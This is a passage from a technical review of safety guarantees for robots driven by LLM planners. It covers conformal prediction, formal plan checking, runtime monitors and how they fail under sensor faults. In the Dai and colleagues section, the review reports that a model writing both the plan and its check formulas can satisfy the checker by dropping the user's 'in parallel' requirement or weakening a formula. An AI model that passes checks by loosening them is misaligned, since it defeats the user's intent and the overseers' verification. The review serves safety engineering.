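Even a perfect measure of disagreement would probably fail to detect the knocked camera, because five answers that start from the same wrong position are likely to agree. The Illinois researchers recognise this danger and count it as a separate kind of hallucination when a model consistently chooses a disastrous action. Their search also found altered prompts that made a model switch to a different action with high certainty.

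### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction provides an error rate, which a measure of disagreement lacks. It does this by ranking a new case among past cases whose right answers people have recorded. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to LLM planners in a system called KnowNo. The language model proposes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each of the five.

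For calibration, Ren and colleagues labelled the correct option in 400 scenarios. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means a bad mistake. For a success target of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st smallest score, q, because (400 + 1) × 0.85 rounds up to 341. In a new scenario, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. Suppose q is 0.8 and someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. If the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl and 30% to the metal one, the system keeps both and the robot asks a person. If only one option remains, the robot acts on it.

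The guarantee holds because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The correct option stays in the set if the score is among the lowest 341, which has a probability of 341/401, or just over 85%. The model's probabilities need not be accurate, since a poor model only leaves more options in the set and makes the robot ask more often. But the 85% is an average over scenarios, not the probability that a particular plan is right.

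KnowNo's guarantee also covers only the choice of plan. When a mobile robot in an office kitchen used KnowNo with a target of 85%, the plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. It asked for help in 67% of trials. Ren and colleagues say the main limitation is that the task guarantee assumes the text describes the objects correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen actions.

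The counting argument requires the old and new scores to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. A change in the sensors after calibration breaks this condition. Suppose a position estimate has random errors of 2 cm, and calibration shows that a margin of ±3.3 cm contains the cup 90% of the time. If a knock then shifts the camera's readings by 4 cm, the same margin contains the cup only 36% of the time. The calculation does not reveal the change, and more calibration data from before the knock would not help. Recalibrating with the shifted camera restores 90% coverage but widens the margin to ±6.6 cm.

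*ELLIPSE* (2026) reports this trade-off for a learned predictor of robot waypoints, which is not a language model. Calibration on clean demonstrations gave the smallest margins and the worst coverage in new conditions. Adding altered demonstrations improved coverage, mainly by making the margins much larger.

Failure detectors have the same problem. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) studied one that reads a VLA model's internal activations and raises an alarm when the estimated risk crosses a conformal threshold. The researchers added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration data. On a real arm controlled by the VLA model π0, this raised the F1 score for detecting failures from 0.41 to 0.54. However, always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because about 58% of the attempts failed. The detector's scores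 are averages over nine thresholds, so the best single threshold may do better. The paper states that the method does not restore the formal guarantee.

Replanning itself can also undermine calibration. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which is not about language models, notes that when a system updates its safety margins, its behaviour changes, which changes the distribution of future errors. KnowNo handles part of this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, scoring each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in a correct choice. The later *CoFineLLM* (2025) also scores a whole scenario by its worst step and still assumes that all scenarios come from the same distribution. In KnowNo's calibration sequences, every earlier action was correct. If the system mistakes a failed step for a success, the robot is in a situation that no calibration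 sequence contained, and the guarantee no longer covers its next step.

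## What does checking a plan before execution guarantee?

A failure detector can raise an alarm only after a step has gone wrong. A plan checker tests the proposed plan against stated rules before the robot moves, when a bad plan has not yet done any harm. It proves whether the plan follows those rules, but only for a formal description of the robot and the room, which can be wrong.

### One rule, worked through

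Suppose the owner of the cup-carrying robot sets the rule "never drive until the arm is retracted", because an extended arm could hit someone. The checker needs this rule in temporal logic:

G(drive → retracted)

G means "at every step", and the arrow means "if the robot drives, the arm is retracted". The checker also needs an action model, which lists what each action requires and changes. Here, picking up the cup leaves the arm extended, a separate "retract" action folds it in, and driving doesn't move it.

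The LLM planner proposes four actions. The checker starts from the reported state, applies the actions one by one, and tests the rule each time:

| Step | Action | Arm before the action | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive to the table | Retracted | Kept |
| 2 | Pick up the cup | Retracted | Kept |
| 3 | Drive to the shelf | Extended | Broken |
| 4 | Place the cup | Extended | Kept |

The checker reports to the language model that step 3 drives with the arm extended. The model writes a new plan that retracts the arm after step 2, the checker finds no violation, and the robot may start. If the model's plans keep failing the check, the loop stops after a set number of attempts and returns no plan.

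Call the plan π, the reported initial state ŝ₀, the action model T̂ and the formal rule φ̂. The checker has proved that

trace(π, ŝ₀, T̂) ⊨ φ̂

which means that the states the plan produces, starting from ŝ₀ and changing as T̂ describes, all obey φ̂. For the real robot, the guarantee is conditional: if the rules are right, the action model is right and the initial state is right, the plan does not break the rules. The checker takes all three conditions as given.

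### Finding a plan that passes

In *SafePilot*, Xu, Liu and Kong (2026) built a complete planning system around this loop. A language model translates the user's rules into logic, and a human expert reviews the formulas once for each task. The tool Spot checks rules about order, and the solver Z3 checks rules about properties, such as that the gripper must be empty before it picks up a block. If the probabilities the model assigns to the words it generates suggest that a task is too hard, the system splits the goal into parts and plans each separately. When a later part keeps failing, the system revises an earlier one.

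In one example, a driver had to visit cities C and D before G. The model's first route reached G without passing through D. The checker returned the route with the rule it had broken, and the next route included a detour to D.

Xu and colleagues tested SafePilot on 50 block-stacking problems with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, and on 50 driving problems with GPT-4o. SafePilot solved more problems than any of the simpler versions they compared it with. With a single attempt, the models solved almost none of the larger block problems. Telling the model which step broke which rule worked noticeably better than telling it only that the plan was invalid. The success rate still fell as the number of blocks grew, even when the models were allowed 20 attempts.

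A checker can also step in before the model has finished its plan. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) pauses a reasoning model at words such as "wait" or "alternatively" and has it write out the plan implied by its reasoning so far. If that plan is valid and complete, the system ends the reasoning and returns the plan. If the plan is safe but unfinished, the model continues. If the plan breaks a rule, the system adds the checker's explanation to the model's reasoning. After three checks in a row find the same violation, the system tells the model to rethink the whole plan.

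They tested three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model on 500 standard planning problems:

| Model size (parameters) | One attempt, no feedback | Feedback after each full attempt | Feedback during reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.4% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 19.6% |
| 14 billion | 54.8% | 83.2% | 78.2% | 90.8% |
| 32 billion | 82.8% | 92.6% | 93.2% | 98.4% |

Feedback during reasoning worked about as well as feedback afterwards, and combining the two worked best. Early checks help partly because models sometimes find a valid plan and then abandon it. In one group of 100 problems, the largest model failed 32 times, and in 27 of those failures it had produced a valid plan earlier in its reasoning.

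Fast Downward, a classical search program, solved all 500 problems. Once someone has formally written the rules, actions and initial state, finding the plan may not require a language model. A language model is more useful for translating an instruction and a scene into that formal description, but the proof does not cover that translation.

### Where the rules come from

The owner's rule contained the word "until", and temporal logic has an "until" operator, written U. A literal translation would be

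(not drive) U retracted

This formula forbids driving only until the arm is first retracted. In the example, the arm starts retracted, so the formula is satisfied before the robot moves, and a checker that works correctly would still pass the failing plan.

Language models can mistranslate the rules that a plan is checked against. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o treated "unless" in an aircraft navigation requirement as a simple negation and lost the sense that one behaviour should continue until a condition occurs. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o was given five worked examples and wrote well-formed formulas 78% of the time, but only 15% of its formulas had the right meaning. It often used names that the system did not define, which can disable a rule without warning. For example, a ban on driving while "arm_out" is true has no effect if the action model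 never sets "arm_out".

Software can correct grammar much more easily than meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), adding tools to a small model, Mistral-7B, raised its share of well-formed formulas from 10% to 93%, but its share with the right meaning only from 7% to 39%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a systematic review, cites a similar gap in GPT-4o's descriptions of planning problems, of which 96.1% were well-formed but only 24.8% were correct. The review warns that a proof based on a wrong specification gives "false assurance".

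Most of these figures come from older models. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements from real software documents. They judged all 450 formulas by hand and concluded that such models are becoming viable assistants for this work. A person still has to check that each formula means what was intended, and someone who does not know temporal logic could easily approve the "until" formula above.

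People also forget to state rules, so *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) takes its rules from a library of known hazards. A language model receives a command with a description of the scene and of the person the robot serves, and lists the dangers in the command. The system matches each danger to a human-written template, and fixed rules decide whether to accept the command, reject it or ask for more information.

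For an accepted command, the templates become a task safety contract with three kinds of condition. For the cup, it might contain:

- **Invariant** (must hold throughout): the cup stays upright.
- **Guard** (must hold before a particular action): the space on the shelf is clear before the gripper opens.
- **Abort condition** (must never become true): a person is within half a metre of the moving arm.

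The checker works through the plan symbolically and tests every condition in the contract at the relevant steps. If the planner cannot repair a violation within a set number of attempts, the system rejects the command. The robot also tests the same contract while it acts.

The gate that screens commands accepted none of 100 unsafe commands and 77 of 83 safe ones. GPT-4o, asked for a decision in a single prompt, also accepted no unsafe commands but only 43 of the safe ones. GPT-4o did better on ambiguous commands, such as one to fetch a bottle whose contents are unknown. It asked for clarification on 91% of them, compared with 28% for the gate. Poor sensing produces this kind of missing information.

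None of these numbers measure the contracts, because the benchmark ended before the system wrote any plans. Obi and colleagues ran the plan check on a real robot but describe the results only in words.

### Safe, but not what the user asked for

A plan can obey every formal rule and still not be what the user wanted. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a planner for several machines working together. A language model writes both a task plan and the temporal-logic formulas the plan should satisfy. A quick check then looks for contradictions in the order of events. It rejects a formula only if every possible timing would violate it, and returns "unknown" when the order alone is not enough to decide, as with most deadlines. A slower program then uses models of the machines' motion to search for an execution that satisfies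 everything. If it finds none, it reports which rule failed and which tasks were involved.

In their main example, two trucks must drive to opposite corners in parallel, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least a metre apart. An arm then unloads them. The planner needed three repairs:

| Plan | Problem |
|---|---|
| Unload while the trucks are driving | The arm would start before the first truck arrived |
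| Drive both trucks straight to their targets | They would meet where their paths cross, after 7 seconds |
| Send both trucks on detours | The second truck would drive 37 metres and miss the deadline |
| Send both along the edges of the square | None; each drives 20 metres and they stay 7 metres apart |

In some runs, however, the model responded to the collision report by sending the trucks one after the other. The new plan was safe and executable, so the program reported success, but the user had asked for the trucks to move in parallel.

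With the distances in this example, driving one at a time would take about 28 seconds, so a formula containing the 20-second deadline would have exposed the change. The check protects a requirement only while some formula expresses it. This design makes that harder to ensure because the same model writes the plan and the formulas, and it can resolve a conflict between them by weakening a formula instead of revising the plan. SafePilot avoids this by keeping the formulas unchanged once an expert has approved them, though the expert could also overlook the words "in parallel".

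Such failures were uncommon. Across seven scenes, GPT-5 produced an executable plan in 128 of 140 runs, and 123 of those plans did what the user had asked. The five that did not came from a household scene and a rescue scene, so the truck failures presumably happened with one of the other two models tested.

Specific feedback mattered here too. GPT-5's success rate was 88% with the full system, 64% when the feedback indicated only that an error had occurred, and 54% when it could not replan after the slower program failed. The quick check added 14 percentage points for GPT-5 but only about 3 for the other models. GPT-5's successful runs took about five minutes on average, which is acceptable before a mission but far too slow for replanning around a person who has just walked in.

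### What the action model leaves out

An action such as "go to the hall" does not specify which rooms the robot will pass through. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must never enter a construction area. The plan goto(hall) does not mention that area, so a checker that reads only the plan accepts it, even if the shortest route to the hall runs through the area.

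GARV expands each action into the routes it permits on a map of connected regions. It then searches combinations of the robot's location, its progress through the plan and the state of the rule. If no permitted route breaks the rule, GARV issues a certificate. Otherwise it returns a route that does. One safe route is not enough for a certificate, because the navigation software might choose an unsafe one of the same length. If the software can be made to follow a particular route, GARV can also look for the shortest safe one.

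In 28 constructed cases, GARV exposed all 12 hidden hazards and gave the right verdict on the 16 controls. Das and colleagues planted the hazards, so the result shows that the method works as designed but doesn't measure how often real plans contain hidden hazards. In 14 further cases with an existing LLM planner and safety checker, the original check missed two hazards. Five other cases produced no verdict because the planner and the checker used different formats for inspection commands.

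The certificate holds only for the map and action descriptions that GARV receives. If workers moved the barriers this morning, or the navigation software uses a doorway missing from the map, the robot can enter the construction area with a valid certificate. The gap between a planner's model and the environment where its plans run can be wide. When Dai and colleagues ran an older planner with GPT-5 for comparison, it reported success in 85% to 95% of runs on its own simplified grid, but none of its plans worked in a household simulator. The failures appeared when the researchers converted the grid paths into the simulator's actions, so the failures reflect the mismatch between the grid and the simulator more than the quality of the planning.

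### When the initial state is false

Suppose the action model and the rule about the arm are both correct. The robot has picked up the cup and been commanded to retract its arm, but the arm has caught on the edge of the table and is still extended. The software records the arm as "retracted" because it sent the command. Someone then moves a chair into the robot's path, which triggers a replan, and the language model proposes driving to the shelf and then placing the cup.

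The checker starts from "retracted", applies both actions and finds no violation. The proof is valid, but the robot then drives with its arm out through a room full of people, which the rule was meant to prevent. More rounds of the loop would not help, because the loop repairs only the violations it finds.

If the knocked camera is 4 cm off, the checker can also approve a release just past the shelf's edge, even with a guard that allows the gripper to open only when the cup is above the shelf. In the lake test, the solver likewise treated the underwater vehicle's reported position as correct when it approved the route.

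The SafeInferCom paper excludes perception errors from its guarantee. Its real-robot demonstration shows where they could enter, because a VLM turns a photograph of the blocks into the initial state before the checked planning begins. GARV does not model perception errors either.

Replanning increases the risk of planning from a false state, since every new plan needs a new initial state. If the relevant facts are right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all the plans in a ten-plan task will start from a true state in only 82% of cases.

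One remedy, which Azran and colleagues use, is conformant planning, in which the plan must work from every initial state that is still likely. Suppose the system assigns a 90% probability to the arm being retracted and 10% to it being extended. With a threshold of 85%, the checker needs to consider only the retracted state, and the dangerous plan passes. With a threshold of 95%, it must consider both states, and the plan fails from the extended one. A plan that begins with "retract the arm" passes from both states and takes a few extra seconds if the arm was already retracted.

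The guarantee now holds with at least 95% probability, provided the probabilities are right. It still depends on the action model, in which "retract" always works. If the arm is still caught on the table, the second command will fail like the first.

The robot can also look again before it acts. The system in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) turns each condition an action requires into a question about the current images. If the answer contradicts the stored state, the system corrects the state and makes a new plan. *PLanAR* (2026) tested such checks on a robot arm sorting fruit. A person took the second fruit out of the gripper and put it back on the table. The robot detected the loss, replanned and finished the task when it ran checks during execution, but without them it carried on with a formally correct plan as if it still held the fruit.

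A second look through the knocked camera, however, would repeat the same error. The arm's joint sensors could settle the question without the camera.

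## Can a runtime monitor be trusted when the sensors are wrong?

A plan checker runs before the robot moves, so it cannot react when the arm catches on a table or somebody walks into the room. A runtime monitor tests the same kinds of rule while the robot acts. It updates its verdict after each new observation and raises an alarm or stops the robot when a rule no longer holds. But its observations come only from sensors, and in many robots these are the same sensors that gave the planner wrong data.

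### A contract during execution

The task safety contracts of Obi and colleagues apply during execution as well as before it. Before each action, the monitor tests the guards for that kind of action and all the abort conditions. After the action, it tests the invariants, then the abort conditions again. Suppose the knocked camera makes the cup appear 4 cm further onto the shelf than it is, and the contract has a guard that the cup must be above the shelf before the gripper opens. The monitor might then produce this record:

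| When | Condition | State estimate | Room | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before driving | Nobody within 50 cm of the arm | Nearest person at 2 m | Nearest person at 2 m | Continue |
| After driving | Cup upright | Upright | Upright | Continue |
| Before opening the gripper | Cup above the shelf | 2 cm inside the edge | 2 cm past the edge | Continue |
| After opening the gripper | Cup upright | Fallen | Fallen | Halt |

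The monitor's third verdict is correct for the state estimate but not for the actual room. Its fourth verdict is correct for both, but comes after the cup has fallen to the floor.

After a halt, the monitor rejects every later action, so the language model cannot override it with a new plan. This is a sensible defence against repeated replanning, but noisy sensors can cause it to halt safe plans. If each check has a 1% chance of falsely reporting a violation, a plan of ten actions, with one check before and one after each, will stop unnecessarily 18% of the time.

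The checks also happen only between actions. A drive to the shelf may take ten seconds, in which a person can walk 14 metres, so the rule about people near the arm also needs a faster check. Yang and colleagues compare this to a known software bug in which a condition changes after the program has tested it. For example, the monitor may correctly find that a corridor is clear, but a person steps in before the robot drives off.

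### A margin for the error

The standard remedy for an imperfect estimate is to enforce a stricter rule than the one the engineer wants. If the measured distance to a person is wrong by at most e, then

true distance ≥ measured distance − e

To guarantee a clearance of 0.5 m, the monitor must therefore require a measured distance of at least 0.5 m + e. With e = 0.1 m, the robot must stop whenever the measured distance falls below 0.6 m.

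Now suppose the camera has been knocked and the true error is 0.3 m. At a measured distance of 0.6 m, the person may be only 0.3 m away, but the monitor will still report that the robot is keeping the rule because it subtracts an assumed error that is now too small.

The threshold also needs a margin for motion. If the arm stops 0.2 seconds after the image is taken, a person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second will have come 0.28 m closer. This raises the threshold to 0.88 m, not counting the arm's own movement.

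Some systems replace an unsafe command with a nearby safe one instead of only raising an alarm. Yang and colleagues say such a filter, called a control barrier function, guarantees the protective distance whatever the planner proposes. However, the filter does not protect against a wrong estimate of the robot's state, because it calculates the distance from that estimate.

### True, false and unknown

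With a margin, there are measurements for which neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is justified. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, defines three verdicts by what an observer can know. The verdict is "true" if the rule holds in every course of events consistent with the observations, "false" if it fails in all of them, and "unknown" otherwise. For the clearance rule at a single moment, with e = 0.1 m, this gives:

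| Measured distance | Possible true distance | Is the clearance at least 0.5 m? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m | 0.60 to 0.80 m | True |
| 0.55 m | 0.45 to 0.65 m | Unknown |
| 0.35 m | 0.25 to 0.45 m | False |

Even with perfect sensors, a monitor cannot always reach a verdict, because it has seen only part of the run. A rule such as "always keep 0.5 m away" can be broken at any time but cannot be confirmed until the robot has finished. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, notes that for some rules, such as one requiring the robot to keep returning to its charger, a conventional monitor will answer "inconclusive" forever. Fischer replaces these verdicts with a prediction and a confidence score. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) instead distinguishes several kinds of "unknown". One means that the rule is undecided but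 the monitor will never observe a violation, which is a much better reason to continue than simply not knowing.

For a safety rule, the robot usually has to treat "unknown" as "false", since treating it as "true" would remove the safety margin. This causes needless stops. Suppose a person stands 0.65 m from the arm, which is allowed, and the measurement error is uniformly distributed between −0.1 and +0.1 m. A quarter of the time, the measurement falls below 0.6 m and the robot stops. Over ten independent checks, the robot has a 94% chance of stopping at least once, although the person was never too close.

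Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, measured how often cautious monitors can certify safety, using recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Their monitors estimate from images how far a vehicle is from breaking a rule, subtract a margin set by conformal prediction, and output either "safe" or "uncertain". One safety rule held at 62% of the moments tested, but the better of two monitors certified only 32.6% of all moments tested as safe, and the other 16.3%. These figures come with a 90% guarantee for a randomly chosen moment, and about 9% of the better monitor's certificates were false. When the researchers required a guarantee for every moment of a drive at once, no certificates were false, but the two monitors certified only 4.3% and 3.0% of moments.

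A car that stopped every time the monitors returned "uncertain" would hardly move. But how often they return that verdict depends on how close to the limit the system normally operates. The same monitors certified 97% and 91% of moments for a rule about clearance in front, which held throughout the test. The results would also be worse with a real camera, because the researchers drew the images as small overhead views from the recorded positions. Like any conformal guarantee, this one no longer holds if a sensor fault develops after calibration.

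### Constant errors and random ones

A margin treats a 10 cm error the same way whether it is constant or changes with every reading. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) separate these two kinds of error in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*. Their monitoring language, RLola, models sensor error as an unknown constant offset and random noise, both within stated limits.

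RLola represents each source of error by a symbol, so an error common to two quantities cancels when one is subtracted from the other, as it should when a monitor compares a cup and a shelf in the same image. Simpler methods store each reading as a range, so they cannot cancel shared errors. If a reading is certain only to within ±10, subtracting it from itself should give zero, but ordinary arithmetic on ranges gives ±20.

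A monitor that keeps track of a constant offset can also detect violations that no single reading proves. Suppose a robot must stay at least 50 cm from both walls of a corridor, and its position estimate has a constant sideways error of up to 10 cm. Early in the drive, the estimate puts the robot 45 cm from the left wall, so the robot kept the rule only if the estimate is at least 5 cm too far to the left. Later, the estimate puts it 45 cm from the right wall, which is acceptable only if the estimate is at least 5 cm too far to the right. The monitor would return "unknown" for either reading alone, but no constant offset satisfies both conditions, so the robot must have broken the rule at least once.

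Finkbeiner and colleagues give a similar example with a warehouse robot on rails. Their live monitor raises an alarm only if more than 65% of the robot's possible positions lie outside the permitted area, and it raises none. A later analysis of the whole recording shows that no single calibration error fits all the readings, so the robot did leave the area. The live monitor misses this because its memory is fixed and it cannot keep every past reading. The analysis comes too late to stop the robot, but an engineer can learn from it that something is wrong before the next job.

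*Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) splits timing errors into an unknown constant delay and a jitter that varies between observations. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) let engineers declare facts about the system, which makes verdicts more precise when readings are imprecise or missing. A declared limit on walking speed would narrow down where a person could be after a lost frame. A monitor can also apply rules to the sensor data themselves. *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* (2026) notes that large, rapid changes in a signal can indicate a faulty sensor. A knocked camera would produce one such jump, but its later readings would look as smooth as before.

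All of these methods work only if the fault leaves some trace in the observations. Bollig describes a system in which a hidden fault changes nothing the observer can see, so no monitor could detect it. In another of his examples, the fault always reveals itself eventually, but there is no limit on how long that takes. The robot with the knocked camera is much like the first system until it begins to touch things, after which it is more like the second.

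### Learning the size of the error

The margin requires a value for e, and engineers seldom have a trustworthy one for a neural network whose errors depend on the weather and lighting. They can instead learn the error from data.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that output a risk, which is the probability that the system will break a rule within a set number of steps. Each monitor calculates the risk from a hidden Markov model, which lists the possible states, the probability of each move between them, and the probability of each observation in each state. Because those probabilities come from limited data, the model stores a range for each one. If vehicles beside a runway drove onto it in 3 of 20 recorded cases, the range might run from 5% to 35%. The monitor then reports the highest risk possible within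 those ranges.

Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if it never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor, which has the same observations but knows the true probabilities. They prove that their monitor is cautious as long as the true probabilities lie within its ranges. The method also assumes that the engineer can list all relevant states and possible moves, and has simulation runs in which the true state is visible.

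The tests included a plane landing while vehicles cross the runway, a robot watching another robot, and a game of snakes and ladders. In one version of the two-robot test, a monitor that used single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, while the cautious monitor, which used ranges, almost never did. However, when the researchers left part of the state out of the snakes-and-ladders model, even the cautious monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. The method also works less well on large models. On a larger airport model, every monitor's output was far from the ideal output, and the largest model exceeded a 12-hour time limit. Speed is less of a problem, since a risk estimate for a model with 2,161 states took about 20 milliseconds.

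The ranges allow for scarce data, but not for a sensor that changes after the data came in.

A perception contract makes the error bound explicit by mapping each true state of the world to the set of outputs that the perception software may produce. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) invert this mapping to find the set of states that could have produced a given output, and make the controller act as if the riskiest of them were true. If the camera reports a car 20 metres ahead in fog, but the true distance could be anything from 12 to 25 metres, the controller drives as if the car were 12 metres away. This keeps the vehicle safe provided the true state is always in the set and any control action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

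They tested the method in a driving simulator with three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, which makes 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With real perception software, the car hit the vehicle in front or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with rain or fog, but in none of the other nine. The researchers had chosen the five kinds of bad weather because they caused trouble. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe. In the other 12, the true state had at some point fallen outside the calculated set.

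Miao and colleagues learned the sets from about 5,000 pairs of true states and camera outputs, and on new data the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If misses were independent, the sets would contain the true state for ten readings in a row only 40% of the time. The results are better than this suggests because a miss matters only when the true state is riskier than every state in the set, and the controller can often recover from a brief miss. One controller accounted for nine of the 12 failures and another for none, although all three used the same learned sets.

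Journeys in the 33 recovered scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. Braking a little early causes much less delay than stopping at every "unknown", so where a robot can take a mild precaution, doing so is probably the better use of an uncertain estimate. But the contract, too, covers only the camera as it was when the researchers collected the data.

### Rules about images

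Each of these rules needs software that turns an image into a distance or a fact, and the error often arises there. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., 2026) omits this step. A pretrained neural network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar scenes get similar lists. The engineer supplies example images of a condition, and the monitor treats the condition as true when the current embedding is close enough to that of an example. Temporal logic then combines such conditions into rules about order and time.

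In one case, the images show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and the rule requires that it stay ungrasped. Over four frames, the distance to the nearest example rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The threshold is 0.409, so the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth frame, when the gripper grasps the object.

The monitor's results depend heavily on that threshold. Kapoor and colleagues either choose the threshold that best matches labelled recordings or use conformal prediction to limit the share of true cases that the monitor misses. In a simple driving simulation, conformal prediction raised the share of goal arrivals detected from 83% to 93% but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%.

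Across three simulated manipulation tasks, the monitor's average F1 score was 0.82, slightly above the 0.79 of the best alternative, but its scores on individual tasks ranged from 0.59 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for a pick-and-place task. On five recordings of real robots, it scored 0.81, while Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model from 2024 with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.39. Because that model is small and older, the comparison does not show that embeddings are better than current vision-language models.

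With this approach, the engineer doesn't have to build a new detector for every rule. But it assumes that the network gives the relevant situations very different embeddings, which it was never trained to do for this robot and this kitchen. In the one recording where the monitor got the order of events wrong, the different stages of the task had similar embeddings. The monitor also still depends on the camera. Knocking the camera changes every image a little, which could push a safe scene over the threshold or an unsafe one under it.

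### When the planner and the monitor share an estimate

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical mobile robot whose camera mount shifts after an impact. The robot then places an obstacle farther from its path than it is, and the planner chooses a route with too little clearance. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, so the robot keeps using the wrong position and gets no new observations that could correct it. If the collision monitor uses the same position, it also accepts the route.

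This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables two components that are supposed to back each other up. It undermines the usual calculation of how much a monitor helps. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous error in 10% of steps, and the monitor misses 5% of such errors. If the misses are independent of how the error arose, only 10% × 5% = 0.5% of steps contain an error that gets through. Now suppose half of the planner's errors come from an estimate that the monitor shares, and the monitor misses all of those. The rate becomes

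5% + 5% × 5% = 5.25%

which is more than ten times as high. Over a task of 20 steps, the chance of at least one undetected error rises from about 10% to 66%.

| Share of planner errors caused by the shared estimate | Monitor misses 5% of the other errors | Monitor misses 1% of the other errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% of steps | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.60% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 1.45% | 1.09% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.05% |

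When the shared estimate causes half of the errors, making the monitor five times as good at catching the other errors barely helps. Reducing the proportion of errors the estimate causes from 50% to 10% helps far more. Testing the monitor with bad plans and correct positions won't reveal this, because such a test measures only how often the monitor misses the other errors.

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every shared error gets past the monitor. A margin makes the small errors harmless, and a few of the large ones will produce readings so strange that the monitor flags them. The benefit of a monitor depends on the share more than on anything else in the table, but nobody seems to have measured it for a robot with an LLM planner.

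### What a second sensor adds

In Yang and colleagues' example, a camera elsewhere on the robot or a proximity sensor on a different mount could prevent the collision by making the robot slow down or stop. That depends on whether the sensor covers the right area, how old its data are, and how quickly the robot can stop.

A second sensor can also test the error bound and reveal a fault that was undetectable with one camera. If two sensors each measure the distance to a person to within 0.1 m, their readings can differ by at most 0.2 m. A larger difference proves that at least one sensor has exceeded its bound. If the knocked camera is wrong by 0.3 m and the other sensor is still within its bound, the readings will differ by 0.2 to 0.4 m. A difference above 0.2 m does not show which sensor is wrong, but it is enough to change the verdict from "true" to "unknown".

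Besides its purchase price, the added sensor requires a mount, power, calibration and maintenance. A second monitor also adds false alarms. If two monitors each needlessly stop the robot in 2% of steps, independently of each other, and either can stop it, needless stops occur in almost 4% of steps. A cheap sensor may also cover only some of the rules. For example, a proximity sensor on the base cannot detect whether a cup is over the shelf.

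Two sensors can also fail together. Yang and colleagues warn that duplicated sensors may share a power supply, a clock, a calibration procedure or the software that processes their data, and that different hardware alone does not make them independent. A second camera on the same bracket moves with the first. Dense fog degrades both cameras and lidar, even though they work on different principles. If the robot calibrates its second sensor against the knocked camera, the two will agree and both be wrong. Touch and joint sensors have much less in common with a camera.

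### Should a language model assist the monitor?

Language models could also help with runtime monitoring. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes using them to draft formal rules from written requirements, fill gaps in the observations, and predict likely next events. For example, a model trained on driving logs might infer from a pedestrian near a crossing that a car is about to brake, which would let the monitor assess the risk earlier. The monitor would remain conventional software and would also check the language model's output. The paper outlines a research programme and reports no experiments.

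Ferrando raises most of the objections himself. Engineers cannot accept a model's rules or predictions without checking them. Calls to a large model may take too long for driving or surgery. Both the model and the monitor have to keep working when conditions change. If a suggestion from the model leads to harm, it must be clear who is responsible. Safety standards for cars and aircraft do not yet recognise this kind of evidence. As a safeguard, he proposes discarding unreliable suggestions and falling back on ordinary monitoring.

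The safeguard works only if the system can identify which of the language model's suggestions are unreliable. This is feasible for drafted rules, because a person can review them before the robot starts. It is much harder for a guess about what a blocked camera would have shown. Filling such a gap replaces "unknown" with "true" based on what is usually the case. If the planner runs on the same language model, the planner and the monitor may also rely on the same wrong guess and fail together.

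Predictions are less dangerous if they can only make the monitor stricter. A warning that a child may run out from behind a door could change "true" to "unknown", and the worst result would be a needless stop. The model's delay also matters less, because the conventional monitor can give its verdict on time and the warning can tighten that verdict whenever it arrives.

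## What do simulators and digital twins catch, and what do they miss?

A simulator can find problems that a plan checker misses, because the checker tests only the rules that someone wrote down. If the robot's elbow would knock a lamp off the table on the way to the shelf, a simulated run shows the collision before the real arm moves. But the software builds the simulated room from the robot's state estimate, so an error in the estimate can make a dangerous plan look safe.

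### Simulators, twins and predicted video

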